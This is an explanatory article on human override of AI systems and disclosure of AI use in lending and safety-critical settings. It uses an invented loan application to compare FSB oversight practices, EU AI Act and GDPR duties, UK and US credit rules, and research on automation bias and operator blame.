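# Human override of AI decisions in finance and safety, and the duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI

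## What override and disclosure mean

Proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) often include two duties. The first is to ensure that a person can overrule or stop an AI system whose decisions can cause serious financial or physical harm. The second is to tell people when they are talking to an AI or looking at content that an AI made. Each duty can mean several things in practice, and a loan application can illustrate most of them.

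### A loan for a van

In an invented example, a self-employed plumber wants to borrow €15,000 to buy a van. A chatbot on the bank's website answers the plumber's questions, collects tax returns and bank statements, and files the application. A statistical model gives the file a score of 580, and the bank normally lends at 600 and above. A loan officer reviews the score and the file and decides whether to lend. If the officer approves the loan, an AI agent (a system that plans and carries out a series of actions with little human input) checks the account details, sends the money and sets up the repayments.

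Banks already use most of these parts. In its June 2026 consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) describes chatbots that handle loan requests and models that approve or decline applications for credit cards and car loans. The agent is the newest part. The FSB suggests human approval, or authorisation by two people, for agents' payments above a certain value.

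Suppose the officer sees that the score is low because the plumber had no income for two months with a broken wrist, and that the plumber has worked steadily since. The officer can lend anyway. Similarly, a member of staff could take over the chat, or someone in the payments team could hold the agent's transfer before the money leaves. If the officer follows the score and refuses the loan, the plumber could ask the bank to have another person review the case.

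The bank could also tell the plumber about its use of AI at several points. It could do so in the first line of the chat. It could explain, when it gives its decision, that a model scored the application. It could label any letter or video that an AI produced. A bank that does one of these may well skip the others.

### What counts as an override

An override is a person's act of disregarding, changing or reversing an AI system's output. The officer who lends despite the score of 580 disregards an output. A colleague who corrects the account number in the agent's transfer changes one, and a reviewer who grants the loan on appeal reverses a refusal. An officer who studies the file and agrees with the score has not overridden it, though the check was still useful. A low override rate could therefore mean that the model is very good or that the officer has stopped checking its output.

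Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A loan officer with this bias starts from the 580 score and reads the tax returns for reasons to refuse. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, a paper that classifies the ways people take part in AI decisions, Baum and Laux (2026) describe a subtler kind of dependence. Their example is a clinician who has used an intensive care warning system for so long that they have absorbed its approach to assessing risk. When this clinician overrules an alert, their judgement comes partly from the system. A loan officer who has read scores every day for ten years could be influenced in much the same way, and would be a less independent check than the job title suggests.

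A solely automated decision is a decision about a person in which no human takes a meaningful part. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". An officer decides on the plumber's loan, but an officer who approves whatever scores above 600 and refuses whatever scores below it adds nothing to the decision. Baum and Laux argue that even this perfunctory sign-off might be enough to avoid the restriction if the regulation is read literally, which is why the definition requires a human's part to be meaningful. They also note that the EU's Court of Justice, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, ruled that producing a credit score can itself constitute an automated decision. A bank therefore cannot be sure that having an officer make the final decision takes a loan outside the restriction.

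For the officer's part to be meaningful, the Financial Stability Board says, people need "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". It lists the belief that human involvement guarantees effective oversight as a common misconception about AI. In the plumber's case, ability would mean that the officer can see the two missing months and tell how much they lowered the score, and authority would mean that the officer may lend below 600. Incentive is the easiest to overlook. If the bank blames officers for every bad loan they approved against the model, but never for a good customer they turned away, most officers will learn to follow the score.

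A bank that bought its model does not control some of this. The EU AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system or has it developed and puts it on the market under its own name, from the deployer, which uses the system in its own work. A provider may sell a scoring tool that shows a score without the reasons for it. The bank, as deployer, can then give its officers full authority to override the score, but they will have little information to help them decide when to do so.

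### Six forms of human oversight

An officer overruling a score is one of many kinds of human oversight. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities and international standard-setters, listed six common forms in its June consultation.

With a human in the loop, no AI decision takes effect until a person approves it. The board gives the example of approving a health insurance claim, where accuracy matters more than speed. It also describes a large international bank whose AI agent looks for new kinds of fraud and proposes rules to catch them. The bank's fraud analysts review and approve every new rule before it goes live. The agent has helped write or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and the board credits it with helping to cut fraud losses by more than 20% in half a year. Likewise, the loan officer must approve the AI's decision on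 the plumber's application before it takes effect.

A human on the loop lets the AI act alone and steps in occasionally or when needed. The Financial Stability Board's example is a bank's chatbot that handles routine questions by itself. Staff receive an alert when software detects frustration in the customer's messages or when the chatbot can't handle the requests. The plumber might complete the whole application without staff reading any of it.

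That alert is already a partial example of AI in the loop, the most confusingly named form, in which people remain in control but use AI to help them monitor other AI systems. For instance, a second program might track the scoring model's refusals and warn the bank's risk team when refusals of self-employed applicants suddenly double. The board expects firms to need such help as they use more AI systems, because there will not be enough people to watch them all. The weakness is that the people in control see only what the second program flags.

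Human in command works at a higher level. Managers decide how much an AI system may do on its own and set limits on it. The board intends this form for highly autonomous systems such as agents. In a fitting example from elsewhere in the consultation, a financial firm starts to use an agent for operational tasks but bars it from all financial transactions until further tests are complete. In the plumber's bank, the head of lending might let the agent pay out loans of up to €20,000, and only to accounts in the borrower's name.

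A kill switch lets a person halt an AI system or reduce what it can do. The Financial Stability Board includes both complete shutdown, which firms can use to disable algorithmic trading, and a gradual transfer from autonomous to human operation. If the loan agent began to pay some borrowers twice, the payments team could stop it altogether or let it continue preparing transfers for staff to send.

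Contestability, the last form on the list, is the ability of an affected person to challenge an AI-based decision and have a human reconsider it. It is the only form that the customer starts. The plumber's case could fit the board's example, in which customers appeal against AI-enabled loan refusals because they suspect unacceptable bias.

The board published its final guidance on 15 October 2026. It still consists of twelve voluntary practices, with human oversight as the tenth, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). The board became stricter on agents, and firms should now set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, according to a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The board also dropped a suggestion that firms treat AI as "synthetic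 employees", on the ground that agents do not reason as people do and may pursue a goal in unexpected ways. A trigger for the loan agent might be a borrower changing the account number an hour before the payout. The agent would then run with a human on the loop for most loans and a human in the loop for unusual ones.

### Approving and supervising

Baum and Laux distinguish those two arrangements by cause and effect, because the words "in" and "on" explain the difference poorly. They ask what happens if the person does nothing. If the process produces nothing without the person's contribution, the person is in the loop and works like a gate. If the process finishes anyway, but the person could have prevented or changed the result, the person is on the loop and works like a switch.

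The difference between requiring approval and allowing a veto is easy to miss on a well-known scale of automation from 2000. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion only if a human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto and then goes ahead, so silence now allows the action instead of blocking it. Suppose one version of the loan agent waits until an employee clicks "release", while another displays the transfer for ten minutes and then sends it unless the employee objects. If the employee is at lunch, the first version holds the plumber's money and the second sends it.

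The two arrangements also fail in different ways. A sign-off gate fails when the person approves decisions without checking them. Baum and Laux still count this as in the loop because the sign-off is mandatory, but it no longer filters out any decisions. An override switch can fail even when an expert is monitoring the system, if the expert notices a problem too late.

Which decision the person is approving also matters. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that needs the driver's consent to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than any driver could react. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route, but can at most adjust the braking settings beforehand. The fraud agent at the international bank has the same layered structure. Analysts are in the loop for the rules because they approve each one, but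 a live rule can presumably stop a customer's payment without anyone approving that stop. Saying that a human is in the loop for payments would therefore be misleading.

Supervision can also come at different times. A supervisor may watch the system as it works, review its logs later, or set limits before it starts. Baum and Laux point out that only a supervisor who can act before an output takes effect can change that output. The others improve future ones. If the loan agent queues its transfers all day, an employee who reads the list before they go out at five o'clock can still change any of them, however many hours have passed. An appeal does not fit neatly into this scheme, because it comes after a refusal has taken effect but can still change it.

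The two sources disagree about whether approving each decision counts as oversight. The Financial Stability Board treats the person who does this as one kind of overseer. Baum and Laux consider approval part of running the process. For them, oversight means standing outside the process, prepared and able to intervene, and they read the EU AI Act's demand for effective oversight in this sense. The disagreement is partly about words, but it also reflects a practical worry. In a small branch, the officer who decides on the plumber's loan is probably also expected to notice if the model is treating the self-employed badly. Someone who handles forty files a day, one at a time, will find it hard to see a pattern across them. Baum and Laux suggest adding an independent reviewer who looks at the decisions in bulk.

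### What the bank can tell the applicant

Interaction disclosure, on which the EU AI Act has a rule, means telling a person that they are dealing with an AI. In the example, it is the line at the top of the chat. This disclosure covers only the conversation, so a plumber who reads "You are chatting with an AI assistant" learns nothing about the model that produced the 580, and could reasonably assume that a human weighed the application from scratch.

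The Financial Stability Board treats these matters separately. In its consultation, it says that firms may tell customers that they are interacting with AI, that AI might materially influence a decision about them, that the AI has limitations, and that they have any applicable rights to an explanation, a challenge or redress. It adds that good transparency does not require a firm to disclose its use of AI in all circumstances. The payout agent is plausibly a case where disclosure is unnecessary. If the right sum arrives in the right account, it is hard to see how the plumber would use the information that software sent it.

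A content label is a notice that people can see or hear, such as a caption on a video in which an artificial presenter explains the repayment terms. Content marking adds a machine-readable signal to material to show that it is AI-generated. The plumber would not notice the signal, but a web browser or social media platform could detect it and display a label. Marks can also protect the bank. The consultation warns of criminals who use AI-generated images or video to get past identity checks. The bank's software could detect a mark in a forged passport photo if the forger had used a tool that adds marks and had not removed the mark.

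### Why proposals join the two duties

The usual argument for pairing the duties is that a person who does not know an AI was involved cannot ask for a human. The Financial Stability Board makes the same connection in its list of risks to consumers, where it warns that without sufficient disclosure of AI's role, customers may be unable to understand or challenge decisions that affect them, or to seek redress. If the refusal letter says only that the application "did not meet our criteria", the plumber has no reason to suspect a score or to ask whether anyone checked it.

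The argument supports contestability well but has little bearing on the other five forms. The officer can overrule the score, and the payments team can stop the agent, even if the plumber has heard of neither the score nor the agent. The argument also supports disclosing the scoring model much more than disclosing the chatbot. The plumber needs to know about the model to challenge the refusal, while knowing about the chatbot helps only someone who wants to talk to a human. A law that required disclosure only of chatbots would therefore do little to help the plumber appeal.

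An appeal doesn't strictly require disclosure either. A bank could offer every rejected applicant a review by a second officer without mentioning AI, and the plumber could request one without knowing that a model existed. But the request would probably be vague, because someone who has never heard of the score has no particular reason to mention a broken wrist.

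## The case for a person who can overrule the system

The plumber's broken wrist is the simplest argument for letting a person overrule a model. The model has a record of two months without income but no field for the reason, which the loan officer can learn from a doctor's letter. A better model would not solve this, because it would not have that information either.

Officers can be worse judges than the model on average and still improve its decisions, if they step in only where they know something that is missing from its data. How often they must be right depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose the bank would earn €1,500 if the plumber repays and lose €9,000 if the plumber defaults. Approving applicants the model would reject then pays only if more than six in seven of them repay. Turning away applicants the model would accept is much easier to justify, because the bank gains if more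 than one in seven of them would have defaulted. A power to override could therefore make a bank more cautious and do little for applicants like the plumber.

Scale also matters, because a loan officer who misreads tax returns harms the customers of one branch, while a model that mishandles gaps in income does so for every self-employed applicant at once. In that case, the power to stop the model helps most.

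### Answering for the decision

When a decision does harm, the customer, a court or a supervisor needs someone who can explain it and bear the consequences. Nobody can discipline a model, and if no person is responsible, the provider can blame the bank's settings and the bank can blame the provider's software. Both may be partly right. People who know they will have to answer for a decision also have a reason to make it carefully.

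Whoever answers for the model must be able to overrule it, because it is unfair to blame people for decisions they had no power to change. But they do not have to approve every loan. The head of lending could answer for the model's refusals in the way managers already answer for rules that junior staff apply.

### Being judged by a machine alone

Some people would object to a purely automated refusal even if the model never made a mistake. They believe anyone who makes a serious decision about a person owes that person individual consideration, which includes hearing their reasons and understanding what a refusal will mean for them. Software that predicts repayment does not do this, since the score of 580 describes how people with similar records behaved.

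The argument for human override is easy to overstate. Lenders used points tables long before AI, and a loan officer who applies one mechanically gives applicants no more consideration than a model does. Some applicants would presumably prefer a model to an official who dislikes their accent. The argument is most persuasive when the stakes are high and the relevant facts are personal.

### Keeping the decision open to challenge

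Applicants know their own affairs better than the bank does and have the strongest motive to find a mistake, so a right to challenge the bank's decisions can help catch errors. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from BEUC, an association of European consumer groups, adds that firms may escape proper scrutiny when customers cannot challenge their algorithms.

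To challenge a decision effectively, a person needs an explanation specific enough to dispute and a reviewer who can change the outcome. No human has to take part in the original decision. A bank could let the model decide every application in seconds and assign its officers to appeals. That might be a better use of their time if most people whom the model wrongly refused would appeal.

### Five abilities in the EU AI Act

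The AI Act mainly addresses the argument about errors, through a rule about product design. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, and lists five things the overseer must be able to do.

The overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies. If the provider trained the loan model mostly on salaried employees, the loan officer should know that before reading a self-employed plumber's score.

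The overseer must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. This is an odd requirement for a product, because much of the bias comes from the workplace. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of this provision, finds that the focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that a duty to enable awareness is hard to enforce. A provider could put a warning above the score, but it cannot control whether the bank penalises officers for every override that goes wrong.

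The person overseeing the system also needs to be able to interpret its output correctly, using suitable tools where they exist. The loan officer first needs to know what the score of 580 predicts.

Fourth, the overseer must be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. A scoring tool that locks every application scoring below 600 would not allow this.

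Finally, the overseer must be able to intervene or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar control, and the system must halt "in a safe state". This is easy for a scoring model, since the applications can wait. It is harder for an agent that moves money, because a halt halfway through could leave the plumber with a loan and no repayment schedule.

All five apply "as appropriate and proportionate" and concern what the overseer is able to do, so a bank could comply even if its officers never overruled a score. The Act has no rule for credit like the one for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

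### The bank's own duties

A provider's override is of little use if the bank gives it to the wrong person. *Article 26* of the EU AI Act therefore requires deployers, such as the bank, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The bank may organise this oversight as it likes. It must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk, and keep the system's logs for at least six months.

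Financial firms that comply with the internal governance rules in financial services law automatically meet the Act's general monitoring duty, and they store the logs with the records they already keep under that law. Complying with those rules does not satisfy the duty to appoint competent overseers.

Firms may be weakest at proving that the person who can overrule the system is competent. According to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), firms tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that it is enough. A chart shows that the plumber's loan officer reports to the head of lending, but not that the officer understands the score or has the authority to lend despite it.

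A bank willing to oversee its system may also lack the information to do so. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff on a hiring system built on another company's general-purpose model. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, they found that the builder of such a system may be unable to get the technical information it needs from the model's developer, which makes meaningful oversight harder for the firm using the system. A lender whose scoring tool relied on an outside model would depend on the same kind of supply chain.

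### Which systems count, and from when

These duties cover only high-risk systems. The financial uses on the Act's list, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, are evaluating people's creditworthiness or setting their credit scores, and assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance. Systems that detect financial fraud are exempt from the credit entry. Trading algorithms are not on the list, so the Act does not require human oversight of them, even though they can lose money very quickly.

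The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) place motor and home insurance outside the high-risk list. They also leave out software that handles health insurance claims, although the Financial Stability Board chose claim approval as its example of a human in the loop. A system that sets a loan's interest rate is outside the list unless it also assesses whether the borrower can repay. The list covers ordinary loans but not credit for leisure travel or for trading securities.

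Whether a system that scores the plumber's credit is high-risk depends largely on the data it uses. The draft treats self-employed people as natural persons, so the rule covers their credit scores. But it excludes a score for the owner of an unincorporated business if the system uses only business data. A plumber's tax return and bank statements probably mix business and personal data, and a model that uses personal income or payment history would be high-risk.

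The chatbot is likely to be exempt, because the draft excludes tools that help people complete an application without taking part in the assessment. The bank could not use this exemption for its scoring model by splitting the model into harmless-looking pieces. The Commission would judge linked systems, including AI agents, as a whole if their combined output materially influences the decision. The payout agent would probably be exempt too, because it acts after the decision.

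Adding a loan officer would not change the classification. The draft states explicitly that a provider cannot avoid high-risk status simply by requiring human involvement, because the classification depends on the system's purpose.

The rules were due to apply in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which include credit and insurance, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Late technical standards were one reason. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed two deadlines and had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Providers therefore still have no official standard for what an overseer's screen should show.

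The rules cover systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2030. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), explains that one lawful sale before the date exempts later copies of the same design. If the bank installs its model in 2027 and doesn't change it, the plumber could apply in 2029 and still have no protection from Article 14. Lenders rebuild their credit models from time to time, but they would now have a reason to delay doing so.

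### When the score is the decision

The older protection comes from data protection law and is based more on the objection to machines judging people. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the regulation's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

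There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the firm must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. The exceptions make more sense if the aim is to ensure that people can turn to a human than if it is simply to spare them the indignity of being judged by a machine. It would be strange to let people sign away a protection of their dignity on a loan form.

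The EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023 (case C-634/21). A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a credit agency. When the applicant asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

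The court disagreed, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. On SCHUFA's reading, no one could have answered to the applicant for that refusal, because the agency would have denied making the decision and the lender would not have known how the score was produced. The court addressed this by attributing the decision to the agency, which did know.

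If the plumber's bank had bought the score of 580 from an agency and its officers nearly always followed such scores, the agency would need one of the three exceptions. But the bank uses its own model, which the SCHUFA ruling does not directly address. The question for the bank is whether its officer took a meaningful part in the decision.

Meaningful human review takes a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but the system remains high-risk under the AI Act. The two laws also give the person different roles. As Baum and Laux observe, lawyers widely read Article 22 as calling for a human in the loop, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act calls for one on the loop. If a bank let its model refuse applicants automatically while a supervisor watched with a stop button, it might satisfy Article 14 but would still be making solely automated decisions under Article 22.

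Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed letting firms use the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. *Digital rulebook* (2026), the Council of the EU's announcement of 21 October, set out member states' position on the wider package. White reported the next day in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that final negotiations come next.

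### What the bank has to explain

People affected by an Article 22 decision can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025 in case C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, after a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used to turn their data into that result.

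The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the outcome. Giving them a formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. A firm that claims a trade secret must show the material to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

A useful explanation for the plumber might be that the score would have been 625 without the gap in income. The plumber would then know which fact to dispute and that disputing it could matter, neither of which would be clear from the model's published code.

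But the GDPR guarantees this explanation only for solely automated decisions, so the plumber may not be entitled to it if the officer properly considered the file. The AI Act partly fills the gap. Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system listed in Annex III makes decisions about them or assists in making them. The bank must therefore mention the scoring model even if the officer makes the final decision. The notice in the chat window falls under a separate rule, Article 50.

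*Article 86*, in the European Commission's text, adds a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. It applies when a firm uses such a system's output to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, and the person believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The plumber would have to present the refusal as a harm of this kind, perhaps as discrimination.

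The right also does not apply where EU law already provides the same one. A commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that it may have limited practical effect because it overlaps with the GDPR. That seems correct for a solely automated refusal, but the right is valuable in cases like the plumber's, where a person took part in the decision.

Regulation 2026/1744 did not postpone Article 86, which applies from 2 August 2026 according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* page. But the exemption for systems already on the market appears to cover the whole Act, so the right in Article 86 would apply to very little before December 2027.

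Neither Article 26(11) nor Article 86 entitles anyone to a second decision. The plumber could learn how the score affected the officer's decision but would have no right under the AI Act to have the decision reviewed by a person. The GDPR would give the plumber that right if the model had refused the application automatically. The EU's revised consumer credit directive, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026, lets borrowers request human review even when automated processing is only part of the credit assessment. It protects only consumers, so it would cover a loan for a family car but not one for a work van.

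### The UK and the United States

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with a more permissive rule. Firms may now make most of their significant decisions about people by automated means alone if they tell people about those decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention, and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information.

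A British bank could therefore refuse the plumber automatically and provide a human review afterwards. The law has largely given up the idea that a machine alone should not judge a person, and relies instead on the right to challenge the decision. But the plumber's wrist injury, the fact that most needs a human reader, is health data. The tighter limits would apply if the plumber told the chatbot about it and the bank used it in a solely automated refusal.

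Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must generally notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application. It must also give the specific principal reasons for the refusal or explain how to obtain them. Telling applicants only that they failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet internal standards does not satisfy the rule.

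The reasons must reflect the factors the lender actually considered or scored, whether a person or a model made the decision. But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "irregular employment" could be enough. Small businesses get similar protection, with looser notice requirements. If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the agency that supplied the report, and the applicant can dispute errors with that agency.

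None of this gives the applicant a right to human review. An American plumber would learn that irregular employment was the problem and could write back about the wrist, but the lender could ignore the letter. The notice also need not mention AI, yet the specific reason it gives is something the applicant can dispute. That weakens the claim that people must know about a model before they can challenge its result.

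### A reviewer in name only

For years, regulators have rejected the argument that a perfunctory sign-off satisfies the wording of Article 22. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, firms cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The review must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. In its guidance, the UK regulator similarly expects reviewers to weigh up and interpret a system's recommendation and to take other factors into account. The 2025 Act put the idea into statute. A decision is solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision depended on profiling.

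In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal also applied the test to Uber's deactivation of drivers whom its software had linked to fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their part was little more than symbolic and treated the decisions as automated. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) connects Article 22 with a later €825 million fine against Uber.

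So the objection misreads the law, but it is more persuasive as a prediction of what firms will do. The definitions cover the reviewer's authority, competence and access to data, but set no minimum time for a review and no expected rate of disagreement. A reviewer who meets every condition can still miss errors. The bank also holds most of the evidence, and an outsider may see it only after someone complains. An investigator in the plumber's case would want to know how often officers had lent below 600, what happened to the officers who did, and how long they spent on each application. An officer who handles forty files in an eight-hour day has twelve minutes for each, which may be enough to read a tax return but leaves little time to call the plumber about the missing months.

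## The case against relying on human review

More time for each file might not make the loan officer a much better check on the model. Some critics believe that people are poor at supervising automated systems, and that laws requiring human supervision end up protecting bad systems. Others worry mainly about the reviewers, who can take the blame for failures they had little chance of preventing. An older argument, from psychology, is that statistical rules predict better than experts, so letting experts overrule them adds mistakes.

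The objection that officers accept every score and the objection that they overrule the model's good decisions cannot both apply to the same officer. But a bank might have both problems in different branches, and it would need to encourage overrides where staff never question the model and discourage them where staff question it constantly.

### The hardest part of the job

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why people struggle to supervise machines. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, studied the control of industrial plants. An engineer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate as much as possible. The operators then do the tasks the engineer could not work out how to automate, and also have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

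Taking over becomes harder when operators no longer practise. An experienced operator can bring a plant to a new level in a few smooth actions, but after a long period of watching screens the same person may overshoot and have to correct repeatedly. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades. Operators who controlled plants by hand sometimes came in up to half an hour before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone responding to a sudden alarm has no time for that, and the plant is most likely to need unusual actions during a fault.

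After about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where very little happens. An alarm can do the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. A firm also installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, and then asks the operator to judge whether those decisions are good, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

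The same thing could happen at the plumber's bank. If the model decides all the easy applications, the officers see only the difficult ones. Officers who assessed thousands of ordinary loans before the model arrived can draw on that experience, but new recruits can't. Bainbridge noticed that the automated plants of the time relied in the same way on the skills of former manual operators. A bank's human review could therefore work well for several years and then get worse as the experienced officers retire, even if the model and the rules stay the same.

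Bainbridge's remedies for the weaknesses of human supervision include letting operators control the plant by hand for part of each shift, training them on simulators, and designing automatic systems to fail obviously instead of masking a growing fault. A bank could copy the first remedy by having officers assess some applications without seeing the score. If people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should work by methods and at a speed that they can follow, even if this is less efficient. But for failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge recommended a reliable automatic response, and advised against building the plant if engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

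### Laws that protect bad systems

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, applied the argument to the law in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Green surveyed 41 policies and found two flaws. First, people cannot do the oversight the policies expect of them. Second, the policies therefore give a false sense of security, which makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms and for agencies and vendors to escape responsibility for the harm. Instead of having to defend an unreliable model, an agency can promise that a caseworker will check it.

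*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) supports both parts of this argument with an online experiment. For a prediction task, 292 people chose between a recommendation from an algorithm and one from another participant. Some had to accept the recommendation they chose, while others could adjust it. Participants preferred the algorithm to an equally accurate human 66% of the time, and being able to adjust its recommendation raised this by 7 percentage points. But they were less likely to intervene when the recommendations were least accurate, and the option to adjust made the final decisions less accurate.

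The participants were not professionals, and they probably had little information that the algorithm lacked. Trained staff may do better. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes research by De-Arteaga and colleagues on workers who screen calls to a child welfare hotline. These workers were less likely to follow the algorithm when the score on their screen was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They could also use the details of the call to notice when a score looked odd.

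The way a system presents its advice may matter as well. In Catalonia, an algorithm called RisCanvi predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, and staff press one button to confirm its assessment or another to modify it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports that staff agree with the algorithm 96.8% of the time, although only 18% of its positive predictions are correct. The agreement rate is weaker evidence of over-reliance than it seems, because it covers all the assessments and most of them may be easy low-risk cases. But staff never have to form their own view before they see the algorithm's assessment, and the researchers suspect that this assessment anchors their judgment.

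Green told the *Financial Times*, in comments repeated in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), that people who review decisions to ban Gmail accounts have many cases and a tight schedule. An employer could fix this fault in the job by hiring more reviewers.

Defenders of human review can reply that many of its failures come from poor design. Green accepts that better design might improve oversight, so the remaining disagreement is largely about who bears the burden of proof. Green wants to replace the general requirement for human oversight with a two-stage process called "institutional oversight". An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. It could then adopt the algorithm only if the public reviewed and approved that justification through a democratic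 process.

Under a similar rule for lenders, the plumber's bank would have to show that its officers actually catch the model's mistakes. That would be a tougher test than Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which concerns what an overseer is able to do. A financial supervisor would probably have to approve the software instead of the public, because voters do not normally make such decisions for private banks.

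Approval in advance is also limited, however, because a model that passed every test in a good year can start to fail in a recession. The bank would then need someone who could stop it before the next review. Institutional oversight could make that person's job much easier, but it would not replace them.

The term "human in the loop" can also mislead people when nobody intends to. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare its use to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. They recommend asking what effect the person has on decisions and whether anyone has measured it. They also point out that legal exemptions can give firms a reason to claim that a human is involved. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, for example, excluded systems in which a human played a role.

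### Who takes the blame

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the people who operate automated systems can absorb blame much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision, except that the operators protect the technology instead of people. When a system fails, the public and investigators focus on the nearest operator, who may have had very little control over it.

One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and let cooling water drain away. Backup pipes could not supply more water because workers had left valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators also had no direct reading of the water level in the steam generator tank. They had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Believing there was too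 much water, they overrode the automatic safety system and shut off the remaining pumps. More than a third of the reactor's core melted.

Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error. The operators had made it worse, but the plant's managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filters that started the accident, and its designers had built a control room that hid the state of the reactor. The case is also a problem for supporters of human override, because the operators had the power to overrule the machine but lacked the information to use it well, and they disabled a safeguard that was working.

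Rules can determine in advance who will be blamed for a failure. Elish explains that an aircraft autopilot meets its certification standard as long as it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, the autopilot has still met its standard, so only the pilot can be found to have failed. Article 14 could have a similar effect in a bank. The provider could show that its screen allowed the officer to override a score, and the officer would then have to explain why they hadn't.

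After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief quickly suggested that the company was probably not at fault, but did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Crash investigators later reported that Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian correctly. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in safety features while its software was driving. The safety driver, who had been looking down before the crash, was supposed to make up for both.

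Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press and the courts focused on the machine and its manufacturer. Elish thinks this was likely because the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the cause. Another likely reason she gives is that the technicians could tell something was wrong only from patients' reports of pain. Bad loans also come to light slowly, so a loan officer may be safer from public blame than a pilot, although the bank's own files record who approved each loan.

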